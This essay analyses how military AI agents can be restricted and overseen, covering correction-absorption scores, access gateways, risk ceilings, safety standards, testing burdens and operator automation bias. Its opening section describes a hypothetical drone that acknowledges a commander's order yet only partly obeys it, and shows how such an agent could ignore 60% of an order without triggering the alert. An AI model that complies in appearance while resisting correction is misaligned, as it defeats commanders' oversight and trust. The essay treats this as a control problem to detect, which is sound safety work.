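Sahoo proposes detecting correction absorption by measuring how much a correction changed the system's behaviour and dividing that by the change the operator intended. A result of 1 means the correction worked fully, and a result near 0 means it had almost no effect. In an invented scenario, eight drones watch a river crossing, and an enemy feeds them false data about a valuable target. The commander orders them to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target, so it scores 0.4.

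Sahoo also measures each of the other failures and uses the lowest of all these measures as an overall score for control. As the score falls, software outside the agent restricts what the agent may do, as an access gateway would. The proposal also rates every action by how hard it is to reverse. When the ratings add up to a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and ask permission to continue. This limit could catch the gradual harm that a simple gateway misses.

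The proposal is conceptual, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration, as the scenario shows. The drone's score of 0.4 is divided by a target of 0.6 to give 0.67, which is above the alert level for that measure, so an agent could ignore 60% of an order without triggering the alert meant to detect it. The drones in the scenario lose some of their autonomy only because a separate measure of the gap between their beliefs and the commander's has fallen to 0.58.

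Sahoo also warns that an enemy could lower the scores to make the software restrict agents that are working properly. Sahoo's suggested defences include keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits. That would make them harder to exploit, but it would also make it harder for the commander to predict when the drones will lose their permissions.

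## Weighing restriction against operational risk

Roper ruled out some functions so that operators could accept the risk of the others. To apply this approach to the invented aircraft, a commander would need to know, for each row of the permission table, how much the mission gains when the AI performs the function instead of the crew and how much harm to expect from the AI's mistakes. The numbers here are made up and share one scale, on which losing the aircraft counts as 100 points of harm.

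| Function | Value over the crew | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 10 | 1 |
| Jammer | 4 | 1 |
| Route | 6 | 3 |
| Weapon release | 5 | 8 |

Let S be the set of functions that the commander turns on, V(S) its value and L(S) its expected loss. The commander looks for the S with the highest V(S) among those that satisfy

L(S) ≤ 5

where 5 is the most that the commander is willing to lose. Weapon release breaks this ceiling by itself. The other three functions add up to a value of 20 and a loss of 5, so the AI seems to be allowed all three.

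But the sum is too low if one mistake can make two functions fail. The AI uses the same picture of the enemy's radars to aim the jammer and to choose the route. Suppose that picture shows a missile site in the wrong place. A pilot running the jammer can still jam the missile's radar when the warning sounds, and a pilot choosing the route may never bring the aircraft within range. If the AI is doing both, it flies into range and jams the wrong radar. If that happens on 3% of flights and the aircraft is always lost, it adds 0.03 × 100 = 3 points to the loss.

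| The AI controls | Value | Loss | Value minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, jammer and route | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Radar and route | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Radar and jammer | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Jammer and route | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Radar | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The best set of functions to permit is now radar and route. Safety reviewers who assessed each function separately would have allowed all three. Four functions make six pairs that could interact this way, and ten make 45.

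### Losses on both sides

The top three sets in the table have the same value after losses. The rule selects radar and route over radar and jammer only because it does not count any loss below the ceiling.

The ceiling also leaves out the crew's mistakes. A pilot who has to run the jammer while flying may jam too late, and the restriction creates that risk. Suppose the expected losses under crew control are 2 for the radar, 4 for the jammer, 2 for the route and 1 for weapon release. The value column already includes these losses, because avoiding them is part of the AI's value, and the jammer's 4 points consist entirely of avoided losses. The total expected loss for the flight is the AI's losses on the functions it controls plus the crew's losses on the rest.

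| The AI controls | AI's losses | Crew's losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Radar, jammer and route | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Radar and route | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Radar and jammer | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Giving the AI control of the radar and the route leaves the total risk the same as with no AI. Giving it the radar and the jammer instead cuts the total by almost half, to 5, which none of the other 15 possible sets achieves. If operational risk means the expected harm from the whole flight, the second set is better, and limiting only the AI's losses leads to the wrong choice.

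A single score does not show who gets hurt. Late jamming mostly endangers the aircraft's own crew, while a wrongly released bomb may kill civilians. This is a reason to cap the AI's losses separately, but a separate cap on harm to civilians would address the problem more directly and would also apply to the crew's mistakes.

The model also assumes that a restriction always reduces value. This may be wrong, since the more restricted language model completed more tasks in the office-software test.

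### MIL-STD-882E

American weapons programmes assess potential losses under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). It assigns each possible mishap a risk level based on its severity and probability. "Catastrophic" severity covers any death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Negligible" severity covers losses under $100,000 and injuries that cause no missed workdays.

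| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. A programme can record a hazard as eliminated only if the mishap cannot happen, which no amount of training or warning can ensure. An order never to turn on the AI's weapon release would therefore leave the hazard in place, while removing the connection would eliminate it. An access gateway falls between the two, as an engineered safeguard, which ranks above warnings and procedures in the standard.

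Under this standard, a failed mission is not a mishap, and operational effectiveness is a constraint on safety work. The value column therefore has to come from another source.

The standard largely avoids using probability to assess software risk. It describes the chance that a software function will fail as "difficult at best" to determine and states that historical data can't supply it. Instead, a programme rates how much control the software has and combines this rating with the severity of a potential mishap to set how rigorously engineers must examine the software.

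| Software control category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no planned way to intervene in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for independent safeguards | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | The same, without the analysis of code |
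| 4. Influential | Informs the operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | None |

Taking authority away from software can reduce the analysis it needs. A program that releases weapons with no time for anyone to intervene is in category 1. If the pilot must approve each release and independent safeguards back the pilot up, the program drops to category 3, and engineers no longer have to analyse its code. This avoids a lot of work for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. If the program has no path to the weapons and supplies no information about targets, it drops to category 5.

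A setting of "act after approval" might not achieve the first reduction, though, because a pilot who judges a target from the AI's own report is not an independent safeguard. A setting of "recommend" doesn't guarantee category 4 either, because that category covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses only for marginal or negligible harm. The AI that led the pilot into the eastern valley supplied information that the aircraft's survival depended on.

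Some of the safety burden shifts from the AI to the gateway, because anything a programme installs to reduce a catastrophic hazard can itself count as a safety-critical item. The exchange is still worthwhile if the gateway is a few thousand lines of fixed code and the AI is a large network that engineers keep retraining.

Programmes must also assess each hazard in every mode of the system. If the pilot can turn weapon release back on, taking off with it disabled should not lower the category for the aircraft in general. The disabled setting can matter for a single test, because the standard allows a separate risk assessment for a named configuration during a particular event. A flight like the U-2's fits that provision well.

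If engineers skip the work required for category 1 software with catastrophic potential, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high, even if nobody has seen it fail. The programme manager then either pays for the work or asks for somebody to accept a high risk. MIL-STD-882E defers to a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.02, on who may accept it. When the standard appeared in 2012, that instruction let programme managers accept medium and low risks and programme executive officers accept serious ones. High risks went to the service's acquisition chief, the post that Roper held in the Air Force in 2020. The users' representative must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

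The current edition is a lightly updated version of the 2012 text. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's standards catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed the version of 27 September 2023 as the most current. Green noted in a 2023 briefing that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. According to a 2024 briefing by DeLuca, a joint working group later identified 62 gaps in it. The briefing also described plans for a successor, MIL-STD-882F, if the department approved one. Without waiting for a successor, the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has worked on its own version of the process, which Mutuel (2024) presented in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*.

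### When every copy fails at once

Paul Scharre's 2016 report for CNAS focuses on what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This potential grows with the danger of the task, the delay before anyone can intervene, the rate of fire, the ammunition aboard and the area within reach. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen, while the Harpy loiters for over two and a half hours and looks for radars itself. If both had the same fault and mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have far more time and space to find a wrong target.

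Scharre's main concern is that identical weapons share their flaws. People make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 100 aircraft each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking friendly forces on a given day. The average is 0.1 failures a day whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more aircraft fail on the same day is practically zero. If they all come from one software flaw that the day's conditions trigger in either every aircraft or none, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 100 fail together.

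An expected-loss ceiling can't distinguish these cases, and neither can the severity scale in MIL-STD-882E, which rates both one death and a hundred deaths as catastrophic. A commander would need another limit, such as a cap of ten aircraft with automatic weapon release turned on at once.

Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. His source is a retired general's remarks on television, and the aircraft were crewed and attacked nobody. The incident is still a good example of one untested condition disabling every copy of a system at once.

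Scharre proposes keeping a person in the loop wherever possible, comparing that person to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. Roper used the same comparison for limits that the crew sets before the mission and that stay fixed during it, whereas Scharre's operator intervenes after the first bad shot. The two approaches work well together, since an operator can stop a failure that nobody foresaw, but only if the permitted functions are slow enough to stop. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* adds that the danger of rapid attacks on friendly forces gives armed forces a selfish reason to keep people as a fail-safe.

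One reply is that rivals won't restrict themselves. Scharre (2018) quotes Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, saying in 2016 that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it held back while others went ahead. This is an argument about value. Suppose a faster enemy raised the value of automatic weapon release on the invented aircraft from 5 to 15. The value would then exceed the expected loss of 8, but automatic release would still break the ceiling of 5. Kendall's point is therefore a reason to raise the ceiling, although it doesn't make a fleet-wide failure less likely. A commander who accepts it should say how far to raise the ceiling.

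Scharre accepts a narrower version of the point for defences against mass attacks, which more than 30 countries can set to fire automatically under supervision. He sees less need for weapons that attack without supervision.

Crews may also be less varied than Scharre suggests. They learn the same doctrine and look at the same displays. If a shared network sends every pilot the same false threat, many may respond in the same way. Patriot crews in 2003 had all learned to trust the same system, but their mistakes came one at a time, which gave commanders a chance to change the rules between them.

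Careful organisations can run dangerous and complicated machines with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. By 2003, it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could match that discipline across all their autonomous weapons. Software makes this harder because developers may retrain an AI every few weeks, whereas a submarine's hull doesn't change after certification.

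Buying software from several companies would reduce the danger of a shared flaw, provided the companies did not train it on the same data, but it would also multiply the amount of testing needed.

### What each switch costs in tests

Ten on/off switches allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Engineers who only want to try every pair of switches in all four combinations (both on, both off, and either one on alone) need just six tests. If the switches are A to J, this set works:

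| Test | Switches on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each switch is on in three of the last five tests, and no two switches are on in the same three. Any two switches are therefore on together at least once, and each is on at least once while the other is off. Both are off in the first test. An eleventh switch would add 1,024 configurations but require only one more test.

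Three switches have eight combinations of on and off, so six tests cannot cover them all. For example, no test turns on A, B and J together, so the tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on.

Testing each pair once can also miss a fault in that pair. If A is the jammer and B is the route, tests 2 and 3 use them together. But the wrong threat picture appears on only 3% of flights in that configuration, so engineers would need 99 such flights to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

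Showing that failures are rare takes longer still. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 2,995, or about 3,000 trials. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total to make the same claim.

| Configurations | Trials at 3,000 each |
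|---|---|
| 6 (the pair tests) | 18,000 |
| 16 (four switches) | 48,000 |
| 1,024 (ten switches) | About 3.1 million |
| 1.25 million (the detailed permission table) | About 3.7 billion |

Adding a fourth switch requires 24,000 more trials, while adding a tenth requires about 1.5 million more, or 64 times as many. The tenth switch is worth adding only if crews will use both of its settings and the choice between them matters.

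A simulator that ran one trial a minute would take almost six years to complete 3.1 million trials, but a thousand copies of it would take about two days. By contrast, 3,000 real flights of two hours each would take 6,000 flying hours for a single configuration. Simulated trials are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the real world, and repeated runs over the same valley in the same weather are not independent.

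Testing ten functions separately, at 3,000 trials each, would take 30,000 trials instead of the 3.1 million needed to test every combination. This is valid only if turning on one function does not change how another fails, and the jammer and the route do not meet that condition. A programme could instead offer the crew five fixed configurations, and 15,000 trials would then cover every combination that anyone could select. For most aircraft, a short menu like this seems better than ten independent switches.

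Updates to the AI add to the testing required. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2026), Fasano and Silva, two US Navy specialists, propose that programmes write "negative requirements", meaning things that a system must never do, and enforce them in a software container separate from the AI. Engineers would check each new version of the AI against the same requirements. With monthly updates, the five-item menu would take 180,000 trials a year. Fasano and Silva based their framework on the literature and a representative undersea programme, not on an experiment. They also found that the department's processes do not yet include a structured method for testing such limits.

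### When nobody knows the failure rate

All these calculations depend on failure rates, which may be unknown for a learned system. Even for conventional machines, expert estimates can differ widely. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates, and a second shuttle was lost fewer than 100 missions later. If the estimates for the hypothetical aircraft were that uncertain, an expected loss of 8 for weapon release would be of very little use. In war, the failure rate may not even be stable, because an enemy who finds a trick that fools the AI will use it as often as possible.

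The usual reply is that a switch limits the consequences of a failure, however likely the failure is. A joint handbook on software safety, which Smith quotes in a briefing, similarly says that if no analysis supports a lower figure, a software error's probability should be set to 1 in a fault tree, a diagram used to calculate the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures behind it. Suppose a wrongly released weapon counts as a loss of 1,000 points and the AI wrongly commands a release on every flight. If the function is off and the gateway lets a forbidden command through once in 100,000 flights, the expected loss is 1,000 × 1 × 0.00001 = 0.01 points per flight, and the commander doesn't need to estimate how often the AI fails.

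The commander does need one for the gateway, but engineers can analyse the gateway much more thoroughly than they can analyse the AI. The calculation also assumes that nothing the AI does, such as sending a malformed message, makes the gateway more likely to fail.

Assuming that the AI always fails is less helpful for deciding what to leave on, because the crew would then do better at every task and the commander would turn everything off. To leave a function on, the commander has to believe that its failure rate is below some threshold. The threshold depends on the consequences of failure, and limiting those consequences makes it much easier to meet. If h is the harm from one failure and v is the value of the function, turning it on is worthwhile when the failure rate is below v/h. The thresholds below use invented harms and consider each function separately.

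| Function | Value | Harm from one failure | Failure rate must be below | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 10 | 20 | 50% | 5 |
| Jammer | 4 | 25 | 16% | 18 |
| Route | 6 | 100 | 6% | 49 |
| Weapon release | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 598 |

Five good trials are enough to justify letting the AI run the radar, while weapon release needs about 600. The commander can therefore know very little about how often the AI fails and still have good grounds for giving it the radar. This is the strongest argument for Roper's bargain. It also holds up better against an enemy's tricks than a calculation based on average rates, because the commander loses only 20 points a flight even if the enemy makes the radar fail every time.

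The figure of 20 is right only if the harm is limited to the radar. If the pilot bombs a target reported by the AI's radar without checking it with another sensor, a false report can do as much damage as a wrongly released weapon, and the threshold falls from 50% to 1%.

Better records could reduce the uncertainty about failure rates. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a draft proposal in the US House of Representatives that would have military personnel and contractors report cases in which an AI caused unintended harm or operated outside its approved limits. Such reports would be most useful for finding faults that several systems share. They would be less useful for predicting the next version's failure rate, since retraining can remove old faults and add new ones.

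Limiting consequences works best when "off" is a safe state, as it is for weapon release on a reconnaissance flight. The launcher that protects an airbase has no safe state. Its commander has to weigh the chance that the launcher will fire at the wrong aircraft against the chance that the crew will miss a missile, and the switch can't eliminate either risk.

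## How well operators set and use the limits

A selectable limit helps only if the operator chooses a suitable setting, keeps track of which settings are active and steps in when something goes wrong. Psychologists have studied people supervising automation for decades, mostly in simulators and often with students. They know a good deal about what happens when automation fails and much less about how well people choose its settings.

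### Mode confusion, automation bias and situation awareness

Mode confusion occurs when an operator thinks a system is in one mode but it is in another. The officer who readied Patriot launchers in 2003 made this mistake. The crew of Air Inter Flight 148 probably made it too. Their Airbus hit a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. French investigators thought the pilots probably wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. In that mode, the same two digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as a 3.3-degree descent. A permission table could cause a similar mistake if "60" meant seconds in one row and kilometres in the next.

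Automation bias is the tendency to accept what automation recommends or does instead of checking it. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) describes a submarine simulation in which participants tracked nearby contacts, classified them and dived when necessary. One group had no automation, another received recommended classifications, and a third had software that did the classifying. The last two correspond to "recommend" and "act" on the invented aircraft. When the software got a classification wrong late in the task, people whose software classified for them were less likely to notice than people who received recommendations. But only the group that received recommendations did worse on its other tasks than the group with no automation, presumably because its members had to read and weigh the advice.

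Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what it is likely to lead to. The crew of Air France Flight 447 lost it over the Atlantic in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected after faulty airspeed readings and left them to fly by hand. They stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash mainly as a case of fading skill, and the accident report cited a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. Lost awareness and lost skill are hard to separate in a single accident, but they need different remedies. A better display might have helped the crew understand the stall, but they would still have needed practice to fly out of it.

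### The 2014 meta-analysis

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled the results of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. By their definition, the degree rises when software does more of a task or takes over a later stage of it, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, ranked them again by result, and measured how well the two rankings agreed with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is

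τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Three degrees of automation give three pairs to compare. If performance improves at every step, τ is 1. If performance is worse at the higher degree in one pair, τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
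| Other tasks while it worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Other tasks after it failed | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The workload result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The method also records only the direction of each significant difference, so a commander can't use the table to estimate how much slower an operator with a highly automated jammer will be after a failure.

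Six of the experiments compared software that only analysed information with software that also helped to choose an action. Across these six, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that operators who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the individual results suggest that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. If there is a real boundary between analysing information and helping to choose an action, the invented aircraft's route setting already crosses it, since "recommend" means that the AI helps to choose the action.

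### Do the results apply to trained crews?

Only three of the 18 experiments used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. As the degree of automation rose, the crews' situation awareness increased and their performance after failures did not get worse.

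Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation), objected that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve in the plant failed, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance and may have had too few crews. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to real work.

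The objection about the valve is the most important for selectable limits. The nuclear result is encouraging for cases where a pilot's jammer is broken but the AI works. However, the AI may also misidentify a radar while the jammer works, and the nuclear experiment did not test anything like that.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) later tested failures of the automation itself, with 204 students acting as air traffic controllers. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, it missed six of 30 conflicts. The students with more automation did not fix significantly fewer of the missed conflicts, but they took 12.1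 seconds longer to fix them, enough time for a missile flying at 280 m/s to travel 3.4 km.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) provides the closest evidence on weapons. It compared manual control, full automation, and a version in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots who controlled weapon release responded faster on a separate monitoring task than those under full automation. This is a practical argument, apart from any moral one, for leaving weapon release with the pilot, although response times on that task do not measure whether the pilot chose the right target.

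Better displays might reduce the penalty. Slides hosted by NASA recommend automation that makes its workings visible to the operator. Onnasch and colleagues found no benefit from clearer displays in their 18 experiments, but had too little data to rule one out.

### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

At least two of the 18 experiments simulated control of several uncrewed aircraft, and neither showed the usual improvement in routine performance with more automation. In one, Air Force personnel who were new to the task routed the aircraft less well at higher levels of automation. In the other, by Cummings and Mitchell, each operator scheduled several aircraft alone, and when workload was low, operators' strategies changed little with the level of automation.

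Operators may do better when they can shape the automation's goals. In another simulation, operators set the goals for software that planned routes for several vehicles. One version let them choose a single goal, and another let them combine as many as they liked with equal weight. With the second version, they had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity, and they changed the goals less often, but mission performance did not differ significantly.

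### Who should change the settings?

In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers fixing its type and level in advance. Researchers call automation "adaptable" if the operator changes the level and "adaptive" if the software does.

An operator knows things the software may not, such as a change of plan heard over the radio. But changing a setting takes attention, and the operator usually has the least to spare when help is most useful. Adaptive software can take over a task without being asked, but this causes mode confusion if the operator does not notice the change.

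Adaptive automation has helped participants in some experiments. In one with simulated uncrewed vehicles, an aid turned on when participants' accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold. They noticed more changes and had a lower workload than when the automation did not depend on their performance.

The timing of a change in automation level may matter less than the change itself. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) compared automation that changed level according to the operator's performance with automation that changed level as time passed. The two groups of operators performed about equally well, possibly because any change of level makes people more alert. But the level changed more often in the performance-based group, so Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up in which pairs of participants get the same changes at the same times.

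Software that adapts also needs a reliable sign that the operator is struggling. Griffiths and colleagues asked the students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. Students were less likely to fix a conflict that the software had missed when they rated their workload above their own average, and more likely to fix it when their trust was above average. But in an earlier experiment by the same group, higher trust had made people slower, so a trigger based on trust could change the level at the wrong time.

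None of these experiments compares an operator's choices directly with the software's. A possible compromise is for the software to suggest a change and the operator to make it. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes research software that works this way. It has an on/off switch for the automation of each subtask and can flash a light to suggest turning one on when performance drops. Researchers can also make the automation unreliable, so they could test whether people turn off the right switch when a function starts to fail.

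### Playbooks and presets

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed letting the operator call a named plan, as a coach calls a play in American football. The team already knows each player's part, so the coach needs only a few words and can add a detail if necessary. In software, a play is a plan with its tasks and limits already filled in. PACT's plays and the Aegis crews' packages of doctrine statements are similar shortcuts. Calhoun, Draper and colleagues applied the idea to one operator with several uncrewed aircraft in *Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control* (2013), though they ran only a preliminary usability test.

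The invented aircraft might have these plays:

| Play | Radar | Jammer | Route | Weapon release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet search | Act, reduced power | Off | Recommend | Off |
| Escort | Act | Act after approval | Off | Off |
| Break contact | Act | Act for 60 seconds | Act | Off |

If setting the levels, areas, durations and emission limits separately takes ten choices of two seconds each, a missile at 280 m/s covers 5.6 km in that time. Calling "Break contact" takes one choice, so the missile covers 560 m. The pilot also can't set an untested combination by mistake.

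The short name of a play leaves out some of what the pilot has agreed to. A pilot who calls "Break contact" to get the jammer working also gives the AI control of the route, and may be surprised when the aircraft turns. If the pilot has turned the jammer off because it is interfering with a friendly aircraft's radio, calling the play turns it back on. A sensible rule would let a play tighten any setting immediately but require the pilot's confirmation before loosening one set by hand. The display could also show what has changed ("Jammer: off → act, 60 seconds") instead of just the name of the play.

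Designers also have to decide which settings apply when a play ends. Restoring the previous settings is convenient, but they may be ten minutes old. Returning to a cautious default is safer if the pilot is distracted, but it could turn off the jammer during an attack.

### The Army War College argument

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that human control of machine-speed systems will be largely an illusion in high-intensity war. They expect sensors and uncrewed weapons to require more decisions than people can make, so decisions will queue up and people will improvise to clear the backlog. They accept that people working with AI will probably do well in some other settings.

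Suppose the AI on the invented aircraft asks permission to jam something every 10 seconds, and the pilot needs 15 seconds to judge each request. After ten minutes the pilot has answered 40 of 60 requests. A new request would then wait five minutes, by which time it would probably be useless.

Hill and Gerras describe three ways people might cope with a queue of requests from the AI. They could bundle decisions, for example by approving every request in a valley at once. They could accept the AI's recommendations without checking them. Or they could change the system's parameters without permission, by lowering the priority of some decisions, allowing longer to respond, showing less information or letting the AI handle more by itself. Selectable limits make the third an ordinary menu option, since the pilot can clear the queue by switching the jammer from "act after approval" to "act". Mission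 planners could rule out that setting before take-off, but the queue would remain.

Designers can also give operators an approved way to reduce the pressure. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2014), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, studied operators who could adjust how often the software prompted them to look at a new plan. On the aircraft, a similar control could make the requests less frequent without giving the AI more authority.

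Hill and Gerras's evidence is one real case and an analogy with a comedy sketch about a chocolate factory. The case is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". But the officer handled dozens of targets a day, and 60 would take only 20 minutes at that rate. The machine's speed therefore did not force anyone to decide in 20 seconds, though the length of the queue may have, since another user spoke of 36,000 targets waiting. Checking those for ten minutes each would take 6,000 hours. Lavender is good evidence that people stop checking when they have a large backlog, but it does not show that they have no time to check.

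ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people on the loop, and warns that they will find it harder to keep up as armed forces commit to buying autonomous systems. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* puts more weight on the risk of falling behind, since a cycle that waits for a person runs at human speed. Others at the War College are more optimistic about human judgement. In a War Room podcast (2026), Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf drew on repeated wargames to argue that AI is good at processing data but can't replace a commander's intuition. They were discussing planning, where a commander can usually take an hour, so they and Hill and Gerras could both be right.

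### Limits set before the mission

A pilot who can't judge 60 requests in ten minutes can still decide the day before that the AI may jam only listed enemy radars over enemy territory, and can ask an intelligence officer which radars to list. This gives the pilot real control without creating a queue of requests. The illusion of control that Hill and Gerras describe arises from approving actions one at a time.

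Two researchers at the US National Defense University develop this reply in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They argue that approval of a strike comes too late, because the AI has already positioned forces and ranked targets by then. They would build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights on everything it does. Their model works rather like an audio equaliser, with lasting objectives as low frequencies, quick reactions to local events as high ones, and a weighting function that strengthens or weakens each.

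The principle is sound, but the model is far from a working control. The article does not explain how an engineer would assign a frequency to a decision to jam a radar, and reports no test. In *Losing the Loop*, the same researchers, Annett and Giordano (2026), also want mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates. Unless these checkpoints were rare, they would bring back the queue at the worst moment.

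Limits set in advance can also fail when the situation changes after planning. Suppose an ally's air-defence battery uses the same model of radar as the enemy and moves into the area after take-off. The AI's list still permits it to jam that radar, so the gateway passes the command. Every setting is as the commander left it, but the ally's battery can no longer detect incoming missiles. Preventing this requires someone to notice the change, and the experiments suggest that people may lose that situation awareness when automation does more of the work.

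Planners can write some of their assumptions into the settings. For example, jamming could drop to "act after approval" unless the system has received a report within the last five minutes that no allied radar is nearby. This works only for assumptions that planners thought to include, and it needs a working data link, which may fail during the battle.

The problem is worse for an operator who controls several aircraft. If each aircraft needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, six aircraft take up 60% of the operator's time and ten take up all of it. Good presets can reduce those routine demands, but they don't help much when one event, such as the arrival of the allied radar, affects every aircraft at once. If the operator spends 30 seconds on each, the sixth aircraft waits two and a half minutes. At 200 m/s, it flies 30 km under settings the operator already knows are wrong.

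The settings also get harder to track as aircraft are added. With three plays for each aircraft, six aircraft can be in 3⁶ = 729 combinations. A single command to tighten the limits on all six would take seconds and would not require the operator to remember which play each aircraft was running, but it would also take the jammer away from an aircraft that was using it to escape a missile.

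## Who may set the limits, and what the rules require

An operator can choose only from the settings that other people have left open. The developer decides what the software and wiring can do. Safety and weapons reviewers decide which of those settings the armed force may use, and a commander decides which of the remaining ones suit the mission. For weapon release on the invented aircraft, the settings left to the operator might look like this.

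| Who decides | Settings they allow for the AI |
|---|---|
| Developer | Off, recommend, act after approval, act |
| Reviewers | Off, recommend, act after approval |
| Mission commander | Off, recommend |
| Pilot, at this moment | Off |

If D, R and C are the sets of settings that the developer, the reviewers and the commander allow, the pilot may choose from

D ∩ R ∩ C

Anyone on the list can remove a setting alone, but restoring it takes the agreement of whoever removed it. This is a sensible default for attack but riskier for defensive systems, such as a launcher that protects an airbase, so commanders have to decide who may tighten those settings as well as who may loosen them.

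The software has to keep these layers apart. Reviewers could digitally sign a file of permitted settings, and the access gateway could refuse any setting not in the file, no matter who requested it. The pilot would then be unable to override the reviewers' limits from the touch screen.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on such locks is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to armed platforms and exempts unarmed ones, however autonomous they are. A flight like the U-2's would probably fall outside it, even if someone bombed the targets its radar found.

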